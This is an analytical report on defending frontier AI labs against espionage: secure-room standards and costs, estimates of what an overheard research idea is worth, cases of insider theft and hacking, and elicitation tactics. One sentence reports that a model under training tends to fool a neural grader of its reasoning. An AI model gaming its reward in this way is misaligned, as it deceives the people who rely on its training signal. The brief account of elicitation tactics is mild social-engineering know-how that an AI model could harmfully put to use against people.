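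The lab could still build to the specification without permission. It would not have the government's inspectors, sweep teams or classified list of threats by location. It would also have to check its suppliers' claims, since the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that prefabricated rooms advertised as "built to SCIF standards" may not qualify. But a company can arrange much of the checking. An acoustic engineer can run the loudspeaker test, and the lab can find out who occupies the neighbouring offices, as the specification calls for.

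### Secure rooms abroad and in embassies

The US government assumes that spies will have better access to a building and its builders outside the United States. It sorts foreign locations and buildings into three categories by technical threat and the building's vulnerability. Every SCIF abroad must have at least one further layer of security around it, such as a guarded compound.

The building work changes the most. At sites that are not under an ambassador's authority, the plasterers and painters who finish the room must hold a Secret clearance in the safer countries and a Top Secret one elsewhere. Materials that inspectors can't examine properly generally have to come by secure transport, and if a courier loses sight of the shipment, nobody may use it in the SCIF. Cleared Americans may also pick some ordinary materials at random from general building stock, up to 35 per cent in the safer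 countries and 25 per cent in the others, so that a spy would not know which sheet of plasterboard to tamper with. In the most threatened buildings, a new SCIF needs a bug sweep before it opens. These precautions would have prevented much of what happened to the American embassy in Moscow.

Embassies also follow the State Department's overseas rules, and the stricter rule applies where the two sets conflict. An embassy's SCIF must be inside its controlled access area and have one of the two stronger wall types, regardless of the threat level. As in every SCIF outside the United States, staff may not bring in personal electronics that can record or transmit.

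The specification sets the same two Sound Groups for embassies as for an office park in Virginia. Under these rules, a lab that paid for embassy standards would therefore get little extra soundproofing. Most of the extra money would go to cleared workers, guarded materials and people to watch them. A lab that builds in its home country needs this less, though it could adopt cheaper precautions, such as buying furniture and video equipment from a randomly chosen shop instead of ordering them in the company's name.

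### A standard under revision

The government has been revising these rules since 2025, and specialists have disagreed about how far the revision has progressed. According to Fisher, the Director of National Intelligence said in January 2025 that all SCIFs in the United States must meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. That October, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), lawyers at Holland & Knight, wrote in *Leasing SCIF Space* as if a new version were already in force. They expected it to require radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and thought many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild.

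But in March 2026 an industry representative told the government's advisory committee that the revised ICS 705-1 was still to come. The 2028 timetable had been based on a requirement for companies to plan their compliance, and the government withdrew that requirement on 4 May. In June Cushman & Wakefield, a property company that helps contractors find secure space, reported in *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) that the 2021 specification still applied and that a revision was coming.

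The revision is mainly about electronic signals. Computers and screens give off faint radio waves that can reveal what they are processing, and TEMPEST is the government's name for protection against this. Under the 2021 rules, a SCIF needs radio shielding only when a TEMPEST specialist calls for it. Shielding would protect conversations mostly by stopping a hidden microphone from transmitting live. Contractors worry about the expense, and the Information Security Oversight Office reports that their representative complained that a new government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk was heading towards rating every situation high-risk. A lab that builds now should probably leave space for shielding, because adding it later could mean taking the walls apart.

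### What a room costs and how long it takes

In early 2025, Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gave a typical cost of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. A meeting room of 300 square feet (28 square metres), large enough for about a dozen people, would come to:

300 × $350 = $105,000

300 × $1,000 = $300,000

A small room would probably be near the top of that range, since it needs the same door, lock and alarm panel as a large one. Shielding under the new rules could raise the cost further. Fisher puts the cost at several times that of ordinary office space. Even so, $300,000 is very little for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing. Converting an entire 20,000-square-foot research floor would cost $7 million to $20 million, which such a company could also afford.

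Time may be a bigger problem than money. Cushman & Wakefield estimates 12 to 24 months or longer to plan, build and accredit a SCIF. Accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. A lab that skipped accreditation would presumably finish much sooner. Even then, many of the ideas its researchers were discussing when it ordered the room could be public or out of date by the time it opened, though the room would protect later ideas.

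### What people carry out of the room

A SCIF doesn't protect against a participant who works for someone else. The government relies on security clearances for that, which involve background investigations and the threat of prosecution. But an official told the advisory committee in March 2026 that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, though people with something to hide may not apply. A lab can check its employees' backgrounds, but it has none of the government's powers to investigate them.

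A secure room can't stop honest participants from taking what they know to their next employer or from continuing the conversation elsewhere. Two people who leave a meeting mid-argument are likely to continue it in the lift or over dinner, where people nearby can overhear them without any equipment.

This is more likely if people dislike using the room. They have to lock up their phones, go through a single main entrance and often sit without daylight. They can't use their own laptops to check a result, so the lab would need to install computers in the room. Under the government's rules, someone also has to log visitors, keep the records for two years and switch on the alarm when the last person leaves. Bonham and Brown think that the design of such rooms affects productivity, morale and staff retention, and recommend natural light and courtyards where security allows. They give no measurements,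 and they sell this kind of design, but labs compete hard for researchers and could hardly ignore the possibility.

Some of the lost time is easy to estimate. Suppose 100 researchers each use secure rooms for two meetings a day, and each visit costs them five minutes for the walk, the lockers and the door:

100 × 2 × 5 = 1,000 minutes

That is almost 17 hours a day, or the working time of two researchers. The figure leaves out conversations that never happen because nobody wants to book the room for a half-formed idea, and those that happen in an unprotected corridor instead.

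## What overhearing one idea would have been worth

Reasoning models make a good test case for the value of an overheard idea, because the main dates are public. These are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI worked on the first prominent one in secret for at least ten months, and a Chinese company published its own training method four months after that model's release. Nobody has shown that a spy overheard OpenAI's researchers in the meantime, but the dates put limits on what a spy could have gained.

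### Ten seconds of speech

In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*. Its model could solve school-level mathematics problems, and some employees thought it might be a breakthrough. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and was trying to improve reasoning through a special kind of post-training. One source compared this to a method Stanford researchers had published in 2022. OpenAI released the result, o1, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described how it was trained.

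The central idea is to give the model problems with checkable answers, let it write at any length before answering, and reward it only when the final answer is right. Saying that aloud takes about ten seconds. Guo and colleagues trained their first version, R1-Zero, almost exactly this way, with a second reward for laying out the answer in the right format. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

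A competent researcher could have thought of that idea in 2023 without help, but only OpenAI knew that it worked and that the results kept improving with more computing power. Other companies had several plausible approaches to choose from, such as training a second model to grade every step of the reasoning. Someone who overheard that OpenAI had settled on the simple approach could have stopped working on the others.

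The release of o1 revealed much of this. OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. It hid the full reasoning from users but published a few complete examples. After that, the ten-second version would have been worth almost nothing to an eavesdropper.

### What DeepSeek still had to build

The sentence leaves out most of the work. Guo and colleagues built a system with four parts, which generated answers, scored them with other models, checked them against fixed rules and updated the model. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps:

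32 × 16 × 10,400 ≈ 5.3 million answers

Some of these answers ran to tens of thousands of words. The team also needed questions that a computer could mark, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in programming. The original test cases for 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites were not public, so the team produced its own. R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. The final R1 needed several more stages of training and about 800,000 further examples.

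Some of the details are as short as the main idea and are not revealed by the finished product, though no spy could have picked up all of this from one meeting. In one test on mathematics problems, a standard training algorithm did considerably worse than DeepSeek's own with one setting at its usual value of 0.95, but nearly as well with that setting at 1. The team also decided against using a neural network to grade the reasoning, because the model being trained tends to find ways to fool such a grader. A rival might lose weeks finding these things out. Such details probably come up more often in debugging sessions than in presentations to executives.

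### How many months a spy would have gained

Someone who heard the idea at the time of the first press report would have known it ten months before o1 came out. If they had heard it in July 2024, they would have been only two months ahead of the release.

It would have taken longer to turn this knowledge into a model. DeepSeek published R1 a little over four months after o1. If it had heard the idea in November 2023 and needed the same four months, it would have had a reasoning model in March 2024, ten months earlier than it did. But DeepSeek trained R1 on top of DeepSeek-V3, which it released only in December 2024. Guo and colleagues think a model like that already has a latent ability to reason, which reinforcement learning draws out. An older, weaker model would presumably have given weaker results. DeepSeek may also have started its work before o1 appeared, in which case four months is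 too short.

A gain of three to six months therefore seems more realistic for a company in DeepSeek's position. A company that already had a stronger model could have gained most of the ten months, and one without a good model would have gained nothing.

Even three months would have mattered for this idea. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capabilities, and attributed this to reasoning models. Few overheard ideas would be nearly as important.

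### A formula for the value of an idea

For an ordinary idea, a rough estimate of what eavesdropping is worth to the thief is:

value = chance of capturing the idea × chance of being able to use it × what it saves before others find it

Suppose a lab finds a method that cuts the cost of training by 20 per cent. A rival that spends $1 billion on a training run would save $200 million per run by using it. Suppose also that the rival starts one such run a year and needs three months to turn what it overheard into working code, after which the idea is useful for the rest of its shelf life.

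If the shelf life is four months, the rival has one month left, and the chance that it starts a run in that month is one in twelve:

$200 million × 1/12 ≈ $17 million

If the shelf life is two years, it has 21 months left and starts 1.75 runs on average:

$200 million × 21/12 = $350 million

The second idea's shelf life is six times as long as the first's, but the saving is 21 times as large, because the three months of engineering use up most of the first idea's shelf life. If the engineering took four months, the first idea would be worth nothing and the second would lose only about 5 per cent of its value.

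The two chances are harder to estimate. Say there is a one in ten chance that a microphone catches the idea clearly enough, and an even chance that the rival can make it work:

0.1 × 0.5 × $17 million ≈ $0.8 million

0.1 × 0.5 × $350 million = $17.5 million

A standard operation by a leading state-backed group costs up to $10 million on RAND's scale. At these odds, an operation of that size breaks even if the idea has a shelf life of 15 months, so it would be worth the cost for the two-year idea but not for the four-month one.

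The formula leaves out two things that could change the answer a lot. A company that can't get more advanced chips at any price would value a 20 per cent saving at more than $200 million, since it has no other way to train a better model. The lab's loss also differs from the rival's gain. The lab keeps its method but loses part of its lead, which could be worth more or less than the rival's saving, depending on how close the two are.

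### How quickly the field catches up

Whether four months or two years is closer to the truth depends partly on how fast AI methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a central estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and date.

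A saving of 20 per cent is about a third of a halving:

log(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ log 2 ≈ 0.32

0.32 × 8.4 months ≈ 2.7 months

So the field as a whole matches a 20 per cent saving in less than three months (1.4 to 4.6 months across the confidence interval), which is equivalent to finding four or five such savings a year. If they all came from one bugged lab and each stayed useful for four months, they would together be worth less than $4 million a year to the thief at the odds above.

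In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether progress is this steady. They removed well-known improvements from small language models to see how much each had contributed. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Together they made it 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7. A thief who collects many small ideas should therefore expect to gain less than their individual values suggest.

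These small improvements could not explain the gains that Ho and colleagues measured. Gundlach and colleagues then found that the transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grew with computing power. They estimate that two advances, the transformer and the Chinchilla result on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data, account for 88 per cent (on a logarithmic scale) of the progress they could reconstruct. They tested models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to much larger ones, so the exact share is uncertain.

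If they are right, most overheard ideas would be worth little to a thief, while one or two in a decade would be worth more than all the others together. The best ones would be worth most to organisations with a lot of computing power, which is another reason to worry more about states and large companies than about small competitors.

Separate evidence covers ideas that make finished models cheaper to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on several tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

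*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares four estimates of the speed of progress and finds that they differ by an order of magnitude. The last column of this table converts each estimate into the time the field needs to match a 20 per cent saving.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Time to match a 20% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Running openly available language models, 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 2.3 months |
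| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 2.7 months |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5 times | 2.9 months |
| Training language models, without the gains that depend on scale | 1.09 times | 30 months |

The first three rows suggest a shelf life close to four months, and the last suggests more than two years. The last row excludes the transformer and Chinchilla, so it is a poor guide to what a large developer gained over the whole period, though it may be a better one for the years between big discoveries.

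None of these figures measures how long a particular idea stays secret. Rivals may match a 20 per cent saving with a different method, but a thief who has both methods is still ahead. The figures for training also leave out improvements made after the main training stage, including those that produced reasoning models.

### A rumour about the Navier–Stokes equations

A dispute in September 2026 shows that a rival may not need to overhear an idea. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying equations for fluid motion in their own time. They used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the best-known problem in this area, which carries a $1 million prize, by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start.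 According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster had announced solutions to several closely related problems 12 hours earlier.

Buckmaster has publicly questioned whether OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work, but has not accused the company of doing so. The method applies a smooth outside force to the fluid, and Buckmaster said in a statement quoted by Live Science that "almost nobody else I know of was working on it". Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof also used this approach. Buckmaster also worried because the pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but has said that they don't know whether OpenAI used their data.

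OpenAI denies seeing the work before the pair released it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, and gave different groups of agents every official version of the problem, including the two with an outside force. It also says the two sides' proofs differ significantly. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a statement about the Codex drafts, which says that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. But the announcement said the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's wider use of OpenAI products had helped improve its models.

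The two sides also disagree about their private talks before the announcement. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted to remove Alpöge as an author, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Bubeck denies this but has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

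Similar methods don't prove that anything leaked. Quanta Magazine notes that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the approach there.

But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the rumour had a large effect. It contained no mathematics and was partly wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but it helped persuade OpenAI to try. OpenAI's agents had a proof 88 hours after they started. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the text the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, or about $6.5 million. If Buckmaster's suspicion is right, OpenAI also heard a hint about the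 method, and a hint as short as "try it with an outside force" is easy to pass on in conversation.

Neither side claims that anyone used a microphone. Buckmaster heard the rumour from a colleague, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain, and a soundproof room would not have stopped that kind of gossip.

The case also suggests that AI agents could shorten the time between hearing an idea and using it. If the three months of engineering in the formula fell to one, the four-month idea would save the thief $50 million instead of $17 million, before allowing for the two chances. But agents at other companies would presumably find the same idea sooner, which would shorten its shelf life. Mathematics is also an unusually easy case. OpenAI needed 17 hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check, while a new training method may need weeks of expensive test runs to show whether it works.

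### Skill that people don't put into words

All of this assumes that the thief can use the idea. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that training a large model is a difficult engineering problem that needs talented researchers, so access to computing power does not guarantee a powerful model. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If skill matters that much, an idea is nearly useless to most people who might overhear it.

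This objection is strong when the thief is unlikely to be able to use the idea. If the chance is 5 per cent instead of 50, the value of the two-year idea falls from $17.5 million to $1.75 million, which is too little to justify a large operation.

It is much weaker for an organisation that already has skilled people. In 2024, DeepSeek's researchers published the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1, and they knew how to train very large models. A team like that can test a one-sentence idea quickly, and its main problem is deciding which of many ideas to test. Knowing that one of them has worked elsewhere, or that three have failed, helps it choose.

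Engineers also share some of their practical knowledge aloud. When a training run fails, they discuss what they changed, what they expected and what they will try next. They may never write most of this down, and published papers tend to leave out the failures. Recording a team for six months would therefore reveal more practical knowledge than overhearing a single sentence, and some of it would not be in any file that a hacker could steal.

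Other parts of the skill never come up in conversation. An experienced engineer may tell from a graph that a run is about to go wrong without being able to explain how they know. The surest way for a rival to get that judgement is to hire the engineer.

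## Research taken by staff and by hackers at Google, xAI and OpenAI

In the best-known cases of suspected research theft at AI companies, a Google engineer copied documents on his work laptop, xAI accused one of its engineers of taking files to a rival, and a hacker read messages between OpenAI staff. All three methods are cheaper than bugging a room, and soundproof walls would not have stopped any of them.

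### Fourteen thousand pages from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train its largest models. He copied internal documents for almost a year from 21 May 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024. He copied text into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google had software to detect staff sending confidential data out of the company, but it did not detect this method.

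Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They said 105 of the documents were trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. These covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. If a page has 300 words, the whole collection would take 467 hours to read aloud:

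14,000 × 300 ÷ 150 = 28,000 minutes ≈ 467 hours

A microphone in a busy meeting room would pick up that much speech in about three months. But Ding could choose what he took, and he got exact technical details that nobody recites in a meeting.

Google found out because Ding was looking for investors. In June 2022 a young Chinese company had offered him the job of chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology. In November 2023 he presented the company at a conference in Beijing. While he was in China, he had a former intern swipe his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work. On 29 December Google's security staff received a tip about what he was doing in Beijing, according to The Wire China. They checked the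 logs from his laptop and found hundreds of uploads, the first made 19 months earlier.

According to the original U.S. Department of Justice indictment, Google also had guards, cameras at most entrances and floors that only some employees could enter. These measures keep strangers out, but they did not keep Ding out because he worked there.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found that Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage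 by US judge* (2026). Ding received 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, and Ding against his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, on a startup programme that had invested in it and on three related firms, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

It is unclear what anyone gained from the documents. Prosecutors said the documents would have let Ding skip large parts of the design process, while his lawyer said he never used them, sold them or passed them on. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But Ding still took 14,000 pages from Google. A trained source who took the same documents and never gave a public presentation might have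 gone undetected for much longer.

A soundproof room would have made no difference. Google could have stopped the copying by keeping the documents on isolated computers in a locked room, as governments do with some secrets. But Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. That is too many people for a secure room, so Google would first have had to decide who needed access.

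### An engineer leaving xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Its complaint says that Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI stock and copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before resigning that July. xAI also says that Li admitted to taking trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

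A month later xAI also sued OpenAI. According to Konduparty (2026), xAI argued that OpenAI had wanted information about Grok's development and xAI's advanced training techniques. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that it did not want or have xAI's secrets.

The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. In June she dismissed the new version for good because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). These rulings did not settle what Li took,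 which is the subject of xAI's separate case against Li.

If xAI's account is right, Li did the copying at almost no expense, using only the access that came with his job. xAI found out within about a month, much faster than Google had. OpenAI apparently gained nothing, since Li never started work there.

A secure room would not have prevented this either, for the same reason as at Google. xAI could sue because it believed files had left the company. If an engineer only describes a training method in an interview, the old employer will probably never find out, and would have little evidence if it did.

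### The OpenAI staff forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Metz (2024) revealed the breach more than a year later in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*.

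OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. If they were right, one person working alone obtained OpenAI's internal research discussions. That would probably be an OC2 operation on RAND's scale of attackers, with a budget of no more than $10,000. OpenAI has not publicly named the hacker.

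The forum was in effect a written record of conversation, since colleagues use such a forum to ask why an experiment failed or argue about what to try next, much as they would at a desk or in a meeting. For a spy, the written version is better than a recording in most ways. The numbers are correct, every remark has a name and a date, and the text is searchable. It also includes discussions from before the break-in, whereas a microphone picks up only what people say after someone plants it.

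The public does not know how much of this the hacker read or understood. A private individual would have had trouble using it, but a state-backed group could have passed the discussions to a company with the necessary computers and staff.

A soundproof room would have helped only if OpenAI's researchers had used it instead of the forum. Researchers can do that for a few very sensitive experiments, but it is inconvenient for a large team and excludes anyone who isn't in the building. OpenAI could have restricted access to the most sensitive threads, which is much cheaper than building a room and would have limited the damage if the hacker was using an ordinary employee's account.

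### Hiring the person who knows

A company can also get a rival's knowledge legally by hiring someone who has it. California, where many of the leading labs are headquartered, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Departing researchers must not take files or disclose their old employer's trade secrets, but they cannot easily forget which experiments failed.

The xAI rulings show how hard this is to challenge in court. Lin considered OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects routine, and warned that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about earlier work. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*, said that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. Aggressive recruiting, suspicious timing and even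 downloaded files are not enough on their own.

A foreign company can recruit in the same way, sometimes with its government's help. Ding applied for a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Such plans encourage people with useful skills to come and work in China. The Chinese company that wanted him as chief technology officer offered 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock, according to the indictment. For the $10 million that a standard operation by a leading state-backed group can cost, it could have paid that salary for 56 years:

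$10,000,000 ÷ (12 × $14,800) ≈ 56

The best researchers at frontier labs would cost far more to hire, as Li's stock sale suggests, and many would not move to China at any salary. But an employer that paid even $10 million for one of them would also get the researcher's judgement, which a microphone can't pick up.

Hiring a lab's staff has disadvantages for a spy. The lab knows who has left and what they worked on, so it can assume the new employer knows about that work too. The newcomer's knowledge also starts to go out of date the day they leave, while a microphone or a source who stays in the job keeps supplying new information.

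An intelligence service that wants such a source has to break the law and may have to pay. A recent American case gives an idea of the sums, although it did not involve AI. In October 2026 a court sentenced two men linked to China's intelligence service to 30 months each. They had pleaded guilty in a case about gathering defence information and trying to recruit people in the US armed forces. EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026) mentions a $10,000 cash drop and a later payment of about $20,000.

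Sums like these might tempt a poorly paid contractor who looks after the meeting-room equipment, but not a researcher who has just sold $7 million of stock. To recruit well-paid researchers, a spy would probably have to use something other than money, such as a grievance, loyalty to a country or threats against relatives abroad.

### A wrong remark at a party

Elicitation requires even fewer resources, because the person who gives away the secret doesn't know they are doing it. An FBI brochure describes elicitation as easy to disguise and deniable, and lists common techniques. One is to make a false statement and wait for a correction. Another, called bracketing, is to offer a high and a low figure in the hope of hearing a more exact one.

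Suppose a stranger at a conference dinner tells a researcher that everyone now trains a second model to grade each step of the reasoning. The researcher has spent four months finding out that this doesn't work, and replies that people will give up on it. The stranger asks whether finding that out takes a few hundred chips or tens of thousands, and the researcher says it's closer to a few hundred. Neither answer would feel like a betrayal of the company, but a rival could now drop the approach and would know roughly how large an experiment was enough to rule it out.

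The stranger needs enough knowledge to ask good questions, plus a conference ticket and a hotel room, which might cost a few thousand dollars. If the researcher becomes suspicious, the stranger can pass as another curious attendee. However, the method produces only fragments, some of them wrong, and a tipsy researcher may be boasting. An intelligence service can partly correct for this by having several people ask different researchers the same question.

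Acoustic protection at the office does not cover conversations in restaurants. A lab can warn its staff about these techniques and, more usefully, tell them exactly which subjects are secret, so that they don't have to decide during a friendly conversation.

### The six routes compared

| Route | Access needed | Cost to the thief | Risk of getting caught | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee copies documents (Ding) | His own job | Almost nothing | Google noticed after 19 months, because of a tip | 14,000 pages; no proof that anyone used them |
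| Employee takes files to a new job (Li, as alleged) | Li's own job | Almost nothing | xAI noticed within about a month | Files about Grok; no proof that OpenAI received any |
| Hacker reads a staff forum (OpenAI) | A way into the messaging system | Unknown, perhaps thousands of dollars | OpenAI noticed but has named nobody | Written discussions of new technology |
| Hiring | A job offer | Hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, or millions | None if the newcomer brings only general skill, but the lab knows who left | What one person knows, with their help in using it |
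| Elicitation | A seat at the right table | A few thousand dollars | Very low | Hints, some of them wrong |
| Planted microphone | One visit, or control of something that enters the room | Up to $10 million for a standard state operation | Highest during installation, then low unless someone searches | Everything people say in one room from then on |

The first three rows describe discovered thefts, so they probably make theft look riskier than it is. The cost of the microphone is an upper limit for a whole operation, and bribing a cleaner in a badly protected office would cost much less.

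Even so, a microphone is hard to justify where one of the other routes works. But it doesn't require the cooperation of anyone who knows the secret, so there is no source who might confess or lose their job. It also picks up things that nobody writes down. How much that matters depends on how much of a lab's research people still do by talking.

### How much of the research is now in writing

Many video-call services can now transcribe a conversation and send everyone a summary. If a lab holds its research review in a soundproof room but uses one of these services to take minutes, a hacker can steal the transcript without going near the building. The transcript is far too small to stand out in network traffic.

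AI agents add much more text. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent of them without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

That can produce an enormous amount of writing. At the prices Willison used for the Navier–Stokes project, text written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about $50 per million tokens. Suppose that only a tenth of the researcher's $2,400 pays for new text, and the rest for material the agents read:

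$240 ÷ $50 = 4.8 million tokens ≈ 3.6 million words

Someone who talked without a break for eight hours would say 72,000 words, so one researcher's agents would write 50 times as much. The tenth is a guess, and most of the text is presumably routine code, repeated attempts and dead ends. But a rival can search it with software and avoid the same dead ends.

Agents' logs can put in writing some of the practical knowledge that engineers used to share mostly aloud. OpenAI's agents now succeed at 79 per cent of the tasks that involve monitoring training runs. A researcher who gives an agent such a task has to explain in writing what to watch for, and the agent's log records what it found. If the lab keeps these logs, a hacker could read much of what a microphone would once have picked up in a debugging session.

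The logs are still incomplete. Agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and they succeeded only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. People have to sort out those failures, often by talking to each other. They also decide which projects should get more computing power and which to abandon. They may make that decision in a few sentences at a meeting of five people, and a rival could learn more from those sentences than from a month of logs.

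So a smaller share of a lab's knowledge now exists only in speech, but that share probably includes some of the most useful parts. This is a reason to protect a few meetings rather than soundproof an entire floor. The protection is wasted if someone types up the discussion and posts it in a channel that hundreds of people can read.

### Break-ins with help from AI

Written research has also become easier to steal because AI helps hackers. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind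 of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the new cases are thought to involve AI. The daily rate was about eight times as high:

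(830 ÷ 16) ÷ (200 ÷ 30) ≈ 7.8

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

These warnings are about organisations in general, most of which have weaker defences than a frontier lab. They don't show that anyone has stolen AI research this way. But they make hacking look easier compared with planting a microphone. An attacker who can try thousands of accounts automatically has less reason to rent a flat across the street to eavesdrop.

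As hacking gets cheaper, phones and laptops in a meeting room also become more dangerous, but a lab can quickly ban them from the room.

### Where spies go when networks get harder

If the labs fix their networks, spies may go back to bugging rooms and recruiting staff, and a lab that had protected only its computers would be badly prepared.

In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with a hire car full of equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi, parked next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. US prosecutors said that October that the Russians sent such teams abroad when remote hacking failed or did not give them enough access. This only partly supports the argument, because the team in The Hague was targeting a computer network rather than conversations. It does show that an intelligence service will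 send people to a foreign city when remote methods are not enough, and that they may get caught.

But spies who give up on hacking a lab's network would not necessarily bug its rooms instead. Suppose, using invented figures, that hacking costs $1 million, recruiting a source in the lab costs $2 million and bugging the right room costs $5 million. If better security raises the cost of hacking to $20 million, the spies will recruit a source. Bugging becomes the cheapest route only if the lab also raises the cost of recruitment above $5 million, for example by vetting its staff and letting very few of them know the whole method.

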